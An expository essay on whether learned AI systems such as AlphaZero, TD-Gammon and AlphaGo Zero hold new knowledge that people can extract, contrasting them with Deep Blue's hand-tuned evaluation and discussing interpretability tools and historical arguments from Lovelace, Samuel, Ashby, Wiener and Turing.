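# Whether Learned AI Systems Can Reveal New Structure to Their Designers

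## Deep Blue, AlphaZero and what the question asks

A learned AI system is a computer program whose judgements depend on numbers that training has adjusted rather than rules that people wrote. The usual kind today is the neural network, which may have millions or billions of these numbers, called parameters. Engineers don't choose the parameters individually, and none of them is labelled. Such systems beat every human player at chess and Go, and scientists rely on them in biology, medicine and mathematics. If a network does a task better than any person, its internals (the parameters and the numbers it computes on the way from question to answer) might contain something about the task that nobody knows yet, and people might be able to find it and learn it.

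Chess is the usual place to start because both hand-written and learned programs have been champions at it. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored positions with a hand-written evaluation, a formula whose ingredients people had chosen and named. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, began with the rules and random moves and learned the rest by playing against itself. The same comparison isn't possible in Go because, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found successful rules of thumb for the game, so the strong programs had to learn.

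### How Deep Blue scored a position

Deep Blue was a parallel computer with 480 purpose-built chess chips. It lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996 and won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe its evaluation function, which turns a position into a score, as essentially a sum of the values of the features, or patterns, found on the board. The chips could recognise about 8,000 features. Some were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square, while others combined several facts about pawns, rooks and kings.

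The table below uses invented numbers and has four features instead of the 8,000. A pawn is worth 100 points, and each count is White's total minus Black's.

| Feature | Count | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawns | +1 | 100 | +100 |
| Rooks on open files | +1 | 25 | +25 |
| Pairs of bishops | −1 | 40 | −40 |
| Holes in the pawn shelter of the king | +1 | −50 | −50 |

The total is +35, so White is about a third of a pawn ahead. Suppose White could give the extra pawn back and repair the shelter. The first and last rows would drop to zero and the total would be −15, so the program would keep the pawn. A grandmaster might object that the king is in real danger. The programmer could then change the last weight from −50 to −120, which would lower the original position's total to −35, and the program would now give the pawn back. Most of the work on Deep Blue's evaluation consisted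 of adjustments like this, on a much larger scale.

Campbell and colleagues work through one real example, the value of a rook on a file (a column of the board). For each file, the chip looked up an entry using five facts: whether an enemy pawn stood on the file, how well the enemy blocked the file (four grades), whether a friendly pawn stood there, how many rooks were clear of their own pawns (none, one or two), and how close the file was to the centre (four grades). That makes 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 entries for each colour. Each entry held a base value and two multipliers, which added to the king-safety score when the file was next to the enemy king. The machine then scaled king safety by the amount of material left, so it counted for very little in an endgame.

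Nearly all of this came from people. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell, who did much of the work on the evaluation, recalled that the team first assigned numbers "off the top of our head", based on experience with an earlier machine. In 1996 the team gave some patterns no value because it was unsure how to use them. The patterns were built into the chip, so if the team had forgotten one, it had to approximate it with a combination of others. Between the two matches, a new chip raised the number of features from about 6,400 to over 8,000, partly to address faults seen in the games against Kasparov.

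The grandmaster Joel Benjamin joined the team full-time in August 1996. He played against the machine daily and sent in notes about moves he found suspicious, including moves it had only considered. In *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), a *New York Times* report, Benjamin gave the example that whenever a pawn exchange would open a file for a rook, Deep Blue exchanged too early. It should have given the rook credit for standing on the file before it was open. Joe Hoane, one of the programmers, had the job of turning such remarks into code. The finished machine had a rule of this kind, which treated a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn as half-transparent and gave the rook behind it about half the value of an open file. Campbell and colleagues consider the rule critical to the second game of the 1997 match.

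The team used software tools for two parts of this work instead of doing them by hand. One tool looked for features whose weights made little difference, a sign that the features needed more context. The other fitted the weights for the pawns that shelter the king. It showed that the team had set these weights systematically too low, and the team raised them before the rematch. The designers therefore corrected a judgment about chess because of an automatic procedure, even though Deep Blue is the standard example of a machine that contains only what people put into it.

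Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor at Carnegie Mellon University, also used a weighted sum, E(P) = Σ Aᵢ Fᵢ(P), where Fᵢ(P) is the amount of feature i in position P and Aᵢ is its weight. In 1988 Andreas Nowatzyk wrote a program that adjusted the weights so that the formula agreed more often with the winners' moves in 868 grandmaster games. Ablett's *Deep Thought's eval tuning program* reproduces Nowatzyk's recollections of it. When the program could adjust whole tables as well as single weights, it produced some strange curved surfaces. Campbell looked them over and recognised known chess heuristics that nobody had written into the formula. For example, the bonus for advancing a pawn had grown steeper near the centre and flatter towards the far end of the board. Campbell had found structure in the fitted numbers, but it came from human games and any strong player already knew it. Nowatzyk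 also found that closer agreement with grandmasters did not necessarily mean better play.

Deep Blue took its opening knowledge from grandmasters too. Benjamin and three colleagues prepared a book of about 4,000 positions by hand. An "extended book" also summarised 700,000 grandmaster games. It gave each known move a bonus or penalty based on how often grandmasters had played it, how strong and how recent those players were, how the games had ended and what annotators had thought of the move. The bonus could reach half a pawn. For endgames, the machine had tables with the exact result of every position with five or fewer pieces.

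No formula of this kind is reliable on its own, because the next capture may make its score wrong. Deep Blue therefore searched through the legal moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each line and worked backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. In the longer searches of the 1997 match, it averaged 126 million positions a second. In three minutes it could search all lines to a depth of about twelve half-moves, and forcing lines much deeper.

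Deep Blue's search produced moves that its makers did not expect. Campbell described cases in which the team thought a move was a bug, investigated at length, and found that every other move would have lost or badly worsened the position. The hand-written evaluation did not make the machine predictable, but it gave the team's investigations an endpoint. They could follow a line of moves to its final position, where the score was a sum of terms they had named themselves.

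### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero also has an evaluation and a search, but almost nothing inside them is the same. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, put a single neural network in place of the formula:

(**p**, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position, θ stands for the network's parameters, and the network returns a list of move probabilities **p** and a value v.

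AlphaZero takes the chess position as a stack of 119 8×8 grids. The current position and the seven before it each have fourteen grids. Six show the player's pieces, with one grid for each type, six show the opponent's, and two record repetitions. The last seven grids in the stack hold the player's colour, the move count, the castling rights and the count towards the fifty-move draw. The input doesn't include the relative values of the pieces, such as a queen being worth more than a knight.

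AlphaZero's network outputs a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program removes the illegal moves and rescales the remaining probabilities. The network also outputs a value v, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

AlphaZero chooses each move by running a Monte Carlo tree search, rather than simply playing the move to which its network gives the highest probability. During training, each search ran 800 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves down the tree, favouring moves that earlier simulations have rarely tried, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to good values so far. The network then evaluates the position at the end of the line, and the program includes that value in the running average for every move in the line. Deep Blue's search instead takes the best score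 at each step. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network better because its errors tend to cancel out, while a best-score search carries the largest error to the top of the tree. After the last simulation, the program counts how often it tried each move from the current position and converts the counts to proportions, which form a second and usually better set of probabilities, **π**.

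In self-play the program makes the moves of both sides in this way until the game is over. The rules then give the outcome z: −1, 0 or +1. Each position from the game becomes a training example, and training changes the parameters so as to reduce

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the network for misjudging the result, the second for giving low probability to moves that the search explored most, and the third for having large parameters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the network gave a knight move a probability of 0.1 and valued the position at +0.2. Suppose also that the search then spent half of its simulations on that move, and that the player lost the game. Training would push the move's probability up towards 0.5 and the position's value down towards −1, with a squared error on the value of (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. As the network improves, so does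 the search, which then produces better training targets. For chess, training took about nine hours and 44 million games on thousands of specialised processors.

A year later, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. The programs ran on different hardware, so the speeds are not directly comparable, but the thousandfold gap suggests that AlphaZero relied far more than Stockfish on its judgement of each position.

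AlphaZero's designers built in some knowledge of the game, although DeepMind describes the program as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. They gave it perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to look ahead and to score finished games. They chose how to encode the board and the moves, and used a network architecture that matches the grid of the board and had already worked well in Go. They also supplied the search method, with settings they had tuned on Go. They ended overlong games as draws and scaled the level of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves. They left out more than they supplied: piece values, king safety, pawn structure, an opening book, endgame tables and all human games.

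### The change in ordinary chess engines

Stockfish, AlphaZero's opponent, is a free program developed by volunteers, and in 2017 it was still the same kind of program as Deep Blue. It scored positions with a weighted sum of hand-made features and ran a fast search on top. In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network, called an NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), alongside the old formula. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, the network in version 14, from July 2021, was trained on billions of positions from Leela Chess Zero, an open re-implementation of AlphaZero. With version 16.1, the Stockfish team announced that it had removed the hand-written evaluation, though the wiki dates the removal to version 16.

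In version 15.1, the Stockfish developers redefined a score of +1 to mean a certain likelihood of winning instead of a one-pawn advantage. This small change shows how far the program had moved from the old way of counting.

People still help design Stockfish's network. For version 18, the Stockfish team added inputs for which pieces are under threat, and for version 19 it removed redundant ones and added inputs for pairs of pawns. Silver and colleagues mention Meep, an earlier program that combined hand-made features with weights that started at random and were learned entirely from self-play. "Hand-written" and "learned" are better seen as the ends of a range, with Deep Blue near one end and AlphaZero near the other.

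### What there is to read inside each system

To find out how Deep Blue scored a rook on an open file, one can look up the entry for rooks on files in its table. The entry has a name, and someone on the team could explain why it had that value. The eight thousand interacting terms were hard to survey, and the team struggled to tune them, but only because there were so many. Each term was in the language of chess players.

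AlphaZero's network is made of layers. Each layer takes a long list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies and adds them according to the network's parameters, and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer produces for a given position are its activations, and the way they encode information about the position is the network's representation of it. The network has no table for rooks, but information about rooks must affect the activations, or the program would play badly. That information may be spread over hundreds of activations, each of which may also help encode something else. Someone inspecting the network can therefore read every number without knowing what it represents.

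AlphaZero is worth examining for the same reason. Its evaluation came from training rather than from a person writing it, and *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) concludes that people might therefore learn more about chess by studying such networks. There would have been little point in studying Deep Blue this way, because the people who could read its tables had filled them in.

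Researchers have built tools to work out what a network's activations represent. Many rely on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If a layer produces 1,000 numbers, each chess position is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and positions in which, say, the king is unsafe may lie further along a particular direction, called a concept vector. This is a strong assumption, though it has worked better than one might expect.

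A probe is a simple model that predicts a chosen property from the network's activations. A researcher collects many positions, labels each one (king safe or king unsafe), records the activations **a**, and fits weights **w** and a constant b so that **w** · **a** + b predicts the label. If the prediction also works on new positions, and works better than the same kind of model applied directly to the raw board, then the network has computed something relevant to king safety. The probe's weights are a candidate concept vector. But somebody has to think of the property before positions can be labeled for it, so researchers can hardly use a probe to look for an idea that nobody has had.

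A sparse autoencoder is a second network that needs no labels. It rewrites each list of activations as a combination of features from a large set, with only a few features active at once: **a** ≈ f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + …, where nearly all the f's are zero. Training finds the directions **d** that make this rewriting accurate. A person then looks at the inputs that activate a given feature and tries to say what they have in common. Sometimes the answer is obvious. When it is not, the feature may be noise or something people have no word for, and a person cannot tell which from the tool alone. Researchers disagree about how far either tool can be trusted.

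### The question in terms of two sets

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) describe the problem with two sets, M for a machine's knowledge and H for human knowledge. The overlap, M ∩ H, includes the most popular human openings, which AlphaZero found by itself during training. H − M is what only humans know. Campbell gave an example from chess endgames. Grandmasters know that rook and two pawns against rook and one pawn on the same side of the board is normally a draw. Deep Blue lacked this knowledge and would have played on, so its team arranged that humans could agree to draws on its behalf. M − H, or machine-unique knowledge, is what a machine knows and no human does, and it is the set that matters here. Schut and colleagues treat its existence in AlphaZero as a hypothesis to test. They complain that interpretability, the field that studies the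 insides of networks, has mostly tried to fit M into the overlap.

Superhuman performance does not prove that M − H contains anything. Schut and colleagues allow that a machine may surpass people through sheer computing power, a new way of reasoning over old knowledge, or knowledge that people lack, but they count only the last two. Deep Blue is the obvious case of computing power, since it beat the best player alive using a formula that human players had supplied.

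The notation is convenient, but it leaves the meaning of "knows" imprecise. Schut and colleagues state that they use "knowledge" and "representational space" interchangeably. But a network's activations can contain information that never affects its moves, and what the network has learned can be false. It therefore helps to specify what someone might find.

The simplest kind of find is a new output. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program's move 37 surprised Lee and the commentators, and people still cite it as a sign of knowledge unique to machines. But systems that don't learn can also make surprising moves, and Deep Blue's surprised its own team. Another kind of find is a new habit of play, which is a pattern across many games. In their 2019 book *Game Changer*, Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan studied AlphaZero's games and described, among other patterns,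 its tendency to advance the pawns at the edges of the board. They learned this from the moves, without needing to look inside the network.

New structure about the world, read from the internals, would be, for example, a direction in the activations that picks out a class of positions calling for the same unfamiliar plan, where no player had seen that they form a class. This is easy to confuse with a new fact about the network. McGrath and colleagues found that early in AlphaZero's training the material on the board accounts for most of its evaluation, and that king safety and mobility become important only later. This discovery is interesting for people who study neural networks, but a grandmaster would learn no chess from it.

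A claim of discovery is hard to assess unless it is clear whom the finding is new to. Being new to the designers is the weakest test. Few of AlphaZero's engineers were strong players, and the same program taught itself shogi, or Japanese chess, so it must have contained many things that were new to them but familiar to professionals. The curves from Deep Thought's tuning program were absent from the formula but already familiar to Campbell, who was not a grandmaster. Being new to leading experts in the subject is a better test. Being new to everyone is a still stronger test, but it is very hard to establish because it requires ruling out that some player already knew the finding or that it appeared in a forgotten article.

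### What a full "yes" would require

We can say without reservation that the inside of a learned system has revealed new structure only if the structure is present in the network, the network uses it, it is new, it is true of the world, and people can learn it. Each of these five conditions can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own evidence.

A probe or a sparse autoencoder tests, at least in principle, whether a piece of structure is present in a network, but not whether the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues are clear that their probes measure a correlation between human concepts and the activations and do not show causation. Similarly, a thermometer on the wall of an engine room indicates roughly how hard the engine is working, but taking it down doesn't slow the engine. To show that a network uses a piece of structure, a researcher has to remove or strengthen it and see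 whether the outputs change as they should.

Whether a pattern is new depends on the comparison group, as noted above, and on how thoroughly people have searched for earlier descriptions of it. A pattern that seems to have no name may already have one in a literature that the engineers do not read.

Truth is the requirement that people most easily forget, perhaps because a system that wins seems trustworthy. A network may rely on an artefact, a pattern that comes from how someone collected or analysed the data rather than from the thing under study. AlphaZero uses no outside data, but it can still learn mistakes from its own games, and Schut and colleagues cite work that found it vulnerable to small adversarial changes. Anyone can test a claim about a chess position by playing it out or analysing it with a stronger engine. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because its ground truth is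 much easier to check than that of science or medicine.

The last requirement is that people can learn what the machine has learned. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task, contains nothing irrelevant, and can be taught. A student who has grasped what a beak is, for example, can use that concept to identify birds that were not in the lesson. Transfer means that people can apply what they learned from the machine to new cases without its help, which takes more than admiring or remembering a move.

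The British AI researcher Donald Michie made a similar demand in 1988, when he proposed three criteria for machine learning. Under the weak criterion, a system uses sample data to improve its performance on further data. The strong criterion also requires the system to state what it has learned in explicit symbols. The ultra-strong criterion further requires that a person who studies those symbols can then do the task better without the computer.

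AlphaZero meets the weak criterion about as convincingly as any system could, if its own games count as the data. It does not meet the strong one, because what it learned is stored in parameters and not expressed as explicit statements. Deep Blue's knowledge, by contrast, was explicit from the beginning, in terms a chess player could follow, but the machine had learned none of it apart from a few fitted weights.

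Michie required the learning system to explain what it had learned, whereas with probes, sparse autoencoders and the search for concept vectors, researchers do the explaining from outside the system. This difference doesn't affect the fifth requirement, which is still that people do better afterwards. Unlike the five requirements, Michie's criteria don't require novelty. A program could pass the ultra-strong test by teaching club players something every grandmaster knows, even if M − H were empty.

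## The view that a machine returns only what people put in

The most sceptical view is that a machine can give back only what people have given it, so M − H is empty and there is no new structure to find by inspecting a network. This view is older than electronic computers, and one of its defenders built a famous learning machine.

### Lovelace and Samuel

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to instruct it to do. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) discusses this remark as one of the main objections to the idea that machines could think. Lovelace added that the engine's job was to help in "making available what we are already acquainted with", which comes close to denying that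 M − H could have any members. She did expect that putting mathematics into a form the engine could process would show the subject in a new light, but in that case people would make the discoveries while preparing the material.

Arthur Samuel of IBM put the view more bluntly in September 1960, in a reply in *Science* to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. According to the extract in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" unless the machine malfunctions. He held that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified.

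Samuel knew what learning machines could do because his own checkers program had improved through play until it could beat him. But the program could consider only the 38 features of a position that he had listed. It used 16 of them at a time, replacing those that contributed little and adjusting the weights of the rest.

Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. The program and its input determine everything that a machine produces.
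2. People wrote the program and chose the input.
3. So whatever comes out was already in what people supplied.
4. If an output surprises them, they had failed to foresee the consequences of what they supplied. The surprise measures that failure and is no evidence of anything new in the machine.

Learning doesn't obviously refute the argument. A learning program changes its parameters by a fixed rule that people wrote. Turing accepted this, but said that the rules that change during learning are of a lesser, temporary kind, and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States.

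### "Determined by the program" and "known to the programmer"

The phrase "already in what people supplied" may mean only that the program and the input determine the output, so that anyone who ran the same program on the same input would get the same result. That is true of any ordinary program. But the conclusion that people can learn nothing from a machine they made also assumes that they already knew its output, which doesn't follow from the output being determined.

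A program P given an input D produces an output f(P, D). A programmer may know P and D perfectly without knowing f(P, D), because working it out may take more steps than anyone can carry out. Turing thought that philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to overlook this because they assume that a mind given a fact immediately knows all its consequences, and so they see no merit in "the mere working out of consequences". An article in Creative Computing (1977) makes the same distinction, accepting that a computer that learns does so because of its program but denying that the programmer can therefore predict its behaviour accurately.

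A chess program given only the rules can produce results that nobody knew. For more than a century, players believed that a king and knight could hold out against a king and two bishops by reaching a certain formation near a corner. In 1983, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had a computer work backwards from the end of the game through every position with these pieces. The computation showed that the bishops usually win, though they may need as many as 66 moves. The program did not learn, and the only chess knowledge Thompson gave it was the rules, which settle the result of every position.

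The argument therefore does not prove that machines cannot teach people anything. Its last step is still partly right, because whether an output is surprising depends on the person who sees it. Turing wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because his own calculations were hurried and careless. A surprising output is therefore poor evidence that M − H has members.

Samuel's quarrel with Wiener was mostly about intentions and responsibility. In Samuel (1981), a set of comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, he still called Wiener's later fears of automation almost paranoid, and complained of people who blame the computer for human failings. He may well have been right, but that doesn't settle whether people can learn from a machine. Astronomers learn a great deal from telescopes, which have no intentions either.

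### How a machine can select more than its designer did

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), took up the problem in a 1952 paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* According to the editor's introduction to a reprint of his *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), Ashby's answer was that a machine that can use information from its own experience may eventually show more design than its designer put into it. On this view, the machine's true designer is the combination of the person who built it and the environment that sends it information.

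Ashby's 1956 paper explains how this could work by treating problem solving as selecting an answer from a set of possibilities. Producing the possibilities is easy. He calculated that, with a suitable code, the collisions of molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out any given equation of 13 symbols more than a hundred thousand times a second. The hard part is rejecting everything except the answer, and a designer can have a machine do that.

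Ashby's example is a man who needs a plumber and knows two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. That choice leads to a much larger selection when his secretary finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits. Ashby had also built a machine on this principle, the homeostat, which kept changing its own settings until four needles came to rest in the centre. He supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, without first working out which would succeed.

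The plumber example is a little too easy, because whoever compiled the directory had already matched the names to the numbers. A large selection yields new knowledge only if nobody has made it before. But Ashby's account fits AlphaZero quite well. Its designers set the goal of winning, and training then selected values for millions of parameters that nobody could have chosen by hand.

But self-play has hardly any environment in Ashby's sense. The program plays against itself under rules the designers supply, and the only other ingredient is chance. Self-play works out consequences of the rules that people had not worked out, so its defence rests mainly on Turing's point about consequences. Ashby's point about the environment applies more directly to a network that learns from measurements, such as those of proteins, because the people who made the measurements don't know everything that is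 in them.

### Wiener and Turing on machines that learn

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the article Samuel was answering, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". As evidence, he cited checkers programs that could clearly outplay their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He allowed that people might in principle come to understand any machine they built, but worried that they might do so only after the machine had finished its task, or even generations later.

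Wiener and Samuel agreed on most of the facts. Wiener conceded that the list of factors the programs could use might be rigid, but he saw originality in their tactics and in the weights they gave those factors. He also noticed that the programs were clumsy in the endgame, because most of them followed the same strategy throughout, and a nearly empty board requires a different one. A learned weight can be new information, since people may be wrong about how much a factor matters. But a program of this kind can't find a factor missing from its list, except by approximating it with the factors already there.

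Turing had already described a less restricted kind of learning machine. He suggested building something like a child's mind, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and then educating it. He expected its teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict some of its behaviour. According to *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, a history of early machine learning, the pattern-recognition researcher Oliver Selfridge argued in 1955 that a program able to identify what was significant for a decision might decide well even if its programmer understood the decision poorly.

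Turing's remark weakens the sceptic's case, because a teacher who doesn't know what is inside a machine can't claim to know everything it contains.

### TD-Gammon

Backgammon was an early test of how much a learning program could add to what people put in. Two players move checkers around a track of 24 points according to dice rolls, and a player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned the game by playing both sides. For each roll, the program scored the positions it could legally reach and moved to the best one.

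The network's output Yₜ estimates how the game will end, given the position at step t. After each step, training changes the parameters w by

Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

where the sum runs over the positions up to step t. The bracket is the difference between successive estimates. The gradient ∇Yₖ records how each parameter affected the estimate at step k, α sets the size of the change, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the correction affects earlier positions. Suppose that the network gives White a 55% chance of winning and, one step later, 70%. Training then moves the earlier estimate up towards 70%. At the end of the game the actual result takes the place of the next estimate, and over many games this information works its way back to earlier and earlier positions.

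In Tesauro's first experiments, the network received only the position of the checkers and no backgammon strategy. It began by playing randomly, but to his surprise it became about as good as his earlier program, Neurogammon, which had learned from the moves of human experts and used features he had designed by hand. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's features to the self-taught network, and the resulting versions played some of the best players in the world.

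| Version | Hand-made features | Training games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiments | No | About 200,000 | About level with Neurogammon |
| 1.0 | Yes | 300,000 | Lost by 13 points over 51 games |
| 2.0 | Yes | 800,000 | Lost by 7 points over 38 games |
| 2.1 | Yes | 1,500,000 | Lost by 1 point over 40 games |

The later versions also looked further ahead, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra training.

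TD-Gammon's best-known lesson concerns how to open with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1. The conventional advice was to use the 1 to move a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. This move, called slotting, risks a hit in return for a chance to build a strong position. TD-Gammon gave a higher score to splitting, a more cautious move that uses the 1 to separate the two rearmost checkers. The encyclopedia article *TD Gammon* reports that tournament players tried splitting and did well with it, and that slotting had all but disappeared within a few years, although it later came back for a roll of 2-1.

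This counts against the claim that a machine returns only what people put in. Tesauro had supplied some expert features, but an expert asked about these rolls would probably have recommended slotting. The program learned to prefer splitting from the outcomes of its own games. Still, the discovery was modest. Players already knew that they could split, and they learned that splitting was worth more than they had thought. The programs strong enough to persuade experts also all had hand-made features, so TD-Gammon can't show that a network would reach the same level without them.

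### AlphaGo Zero

The first AlphaGo began by imitating human games of Go. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in October 2017, used no human games or hand-made features and learned in nearly the same way as AlphaZero. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

For comparison, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, also trained a second network with the same architecture on games between people. This network predicted professional players' moves better than the self-play network did. But the self-play program was a much stronger player, and it overtook the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training.

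Together, the two results suggest that AlphaGo Zero's departures from professional play were on the whole improvements. Either result alone would be weak evidence of this, because a program that moves at random also predicts professionals' moves badly, and a stronger program might simply make the usual human moves with fewer blunders. The designers had supplied nothing that indicated which professional moves were mistaken.

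AlphaGo Zero's development supports this reading. During training it found several of the standard corner sequences (joseki) that professionals play, and it later came to favour variations that professionals had not known. It also learned surprisingly late about ladders, long chases across the board that human beginners meet in their first lessons. A system that was somehow copying human knowledge would be unlikely to acquire it in this order. However, all of this evidence comes from the program's play, and it does not show whether the network contains new concepts or is only better at weighing familiar ones.

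### Systems trained on human writing

The sceptical view looks stronger for large language models, because people wrote most of what these models learn from. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans gave it a modern form in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*, published in *Science* in March 2025. They argue that people should stop thinking of such models mainly as intelligent agents, and compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know about their own needs and costs into one number. Similarly, a language model condenses an enormous amount of text into a form that people can question and recombine.

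This is a subtler claim than Samuel's. Every piece of information behind a price comes from somebody, but no single trader has all of it, so each of them can learn something new from the price. The same can happen with published research. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder that cuts off circulation to the fingers in the cold. He found no paper that connected the two findings, and he suggested fish oil as a treatment. A small trial later gave the idea some support.

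If a language model contained a connection like Swanson's, that connection would belong to M − H if H means everything that some person actually knows, but not if H means everything that follows from what people have written. The first definition is closer to what people usually mean by a discovery. A language model could therefore contain new knowledge even if the cultural-technology argument is right, though much of that knowledge would probably consist of human ideas in new combinations. Even this limit is becoming less clear, because developers now also train language models by trial and error on mathematics and programming tasks, where a computer can check the answer and the model doesn't need a human example to copy.

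The argument is much weaker against self-play. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, so it found for itself the many things it shares with human players. When someone claims to have read a new concept from a self-play network, the network can't have copied it from people, but professionals may have taught it for centuries. An unfamiliar concept in a language model, by contrast, may come from a book or article that the researcher has never seen, and companies rarely publish the full training text for anyone to search.

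## The view that a network's internals hold knowledge people can extract

Nobody knows everything that a trained network contains, not even the people who trained it. Some researchers think that part of what a network has learned is knowledge people lack, and that people can find and learn it with the right tools.

### A microscope on the data

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, thinks of a trained network as an instrument for looking at its data. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) and warned that this was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. Researchers train a network to predict a body of data, give it no power to act, and then inspect it to find out what it has learned. Nick Cammarata coined the name "microscope AI" for a network used this way.

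Olah explains the idea with Google Translate. People normally type in a sentence and read the translation. A microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge the network had to learn to translate. A linguist might use it to look for a grammatical regularity that nobody had described, without requesting a translation.

In an older essay that Hubinger quotes, Olah compared studying a model to looking through a telescope. The viewer learns a little about the telescope, but what they learn about the stars is more remarkable. He thought that understanding a model has to involve understanding the data it works on. The same distinction applies to new facts about AlphaZero and new facts about chess, and Olah is betting that the first kind leads to the second.

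Researchers can test their tools for reading internals on a network that has learned something people already understand, then check what they find against that understanding. The best-known test of this kind, described below, uses a small network that does arithmetic.

### Kim's programme and Goodfire's

Been Kim, a computer scientist who worked on both of the AlphaZero studies mentioned earlier, wants people to use machines as teachers. Schut and colleagues, including Kim, propose to "demand" that AI systems teach people the principles behind their decisions. They expect M − H to contain both new concepts and new connections between familiar ones, and they tried to teach four grandmasters some of AlphaZero's concepts.

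Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability work, makes the most ambitious claims. In its *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho writes that scientific models have developed conceptual frameworks that "may transcend current human understanding". He predicts that extracting insights from superhuman models will become one of the main ways of doing science. His example is genomics, where a model trained on millions of DNA sequences might contain biological principles that no biologist has formulated. Goodfire also advertises findings "that do not surface from outputs alone". This is a stronger claim, because it means people would miss something if they used only the model's predictions.

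Ho argues that a model with superhuman abilities must have fairly sophisticated representations. This doesn't imply that the representations go beyond what people understand, and Ho says only that they may.

### Which steps are arguments and which are bets

The reasoning that these researchers share has four steps.

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| A system that outperforms every person has information that people lack | An argument, with a gap |
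| Training produces reusable abstractions rather than a store of memorised cases | Mostly an empirical bet |
| Researchers can locate these abstractions in the activations | An empirical bet |
| People can learn them | An empirical bet |

Deep Blue exposed the gap in the first step, which is that a machine can also win by computing more. The gap is smaller for a network that reads a medical scan in one pass, since it doesn't search through millions of possibilities. But even this network may outperform doctors only because it applies the familiar signs consistently and never gets tired. To rule this out, one would have to show that people still do worse when they have plenty of time and a good formula for weighing everything they know.

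There is at least a partial argument for the second step. A network with enough parameters can memorise its training cases, but that helps little with new ones, so a network that does well on new cases must have learned something general. This doesn't show that it has learned a few clean concepts, because thousands of overlapping rules of thumb might work just as well. Olah is optimistic because stronger models have seemed easier to read. He found clearer concepts in the image classifier InceptionV1 than in the weaker AlexNet, and thinks that weak models use muddled concepts because they have no room for the full ones. He expects the trend to last until roughly human-level performance, after which the concepts may become alien to people.

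Olah compares the third step to running a compiler backwards, so that a network goes in and readable code comes out. Hubinger reports that Olah expects the code to be faithful to the network and understandable, though possibly as long as the entire Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Ho points out that researchers have advantages that biologists lack. They can see every parameter and activation, and they can repeat any experiment as often as they like. But they have always had this access, and networks have still been hard to read. Ho concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people will eventually be able to explain.

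The fourth step may fail even if the third succeeds. A person could understand each line of a program the size of the Linux kernel and still not keep enough of it in mind to use it.

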